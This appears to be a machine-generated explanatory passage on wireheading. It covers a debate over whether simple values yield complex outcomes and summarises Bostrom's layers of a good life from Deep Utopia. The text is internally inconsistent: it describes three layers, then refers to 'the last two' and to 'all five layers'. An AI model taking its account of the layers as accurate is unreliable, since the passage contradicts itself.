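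A commenter made the converse point that simple values can produce complicated results. Winning at Go is a simple goal, but people have written extremely elaborate programs to achieve it. Filling the universe with orgasmium might require travel between galaxies, nuclear fusion and the defeat of rival civilisations.

Others replied that this confuses difficulty with complexity. They were using "complex" in the technical sense, meaning that something takes a lot of information to describe. A simple request can have complex answers. For example, some numbers whose sine is zero are multiples of π so large and irregular that writing one down would take a whole page, though zero is also an answer. If a request has any answer, at least one can be described about as briefly as the request itself, such as by calling it "the first answer you would find by checking every possibility in order".

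The technical argument doesn't settle what people would want from such a future. Even if keeping a wirehead in bliss took a million sophisticated machines, they wouldn't provide the growth, challenge and relationships that MixedNuts wanted.

### Pleasure as one layer

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores what people could live for if technology did all necessary work and let them change their own minds at will. He describes several layers of a good life and calls them rings of defence against the worry that such a life would be empty. The first is pleasure, which he considers a very large benefit. The second is the quality of the experiences that accompany the pleasure, such as understanding something true or appreciating something beautiful. The third is activity people do for its own sake.

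The last two layers give people purposes. Someone can choose a goal that needs effort, for example by taking up a game whose rules forbid shortcuts. Purposes can also come from traditions and other people. If your grandmother wants *you* to sing at her birthday, a machine with a better voice can't do it for you.

Bostrom also distinguishes feeling bored from living a life that is in fact boring. Technology could remove the feeling, as muflax wanted, without making the life more interesting.

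muflax could stop at the first layer, while MixedNuts would want them all. But the layers can often go together. If singing to your grandmother normally gives you 6 units of pleasure and your ceiling is 10, a wire that gave you the other 4 while you sang would leave the song, the birthday and your grandmother as they were. Someone who values all five layers could welcome that wire, and would object only if it made them stop caring whether they sang.
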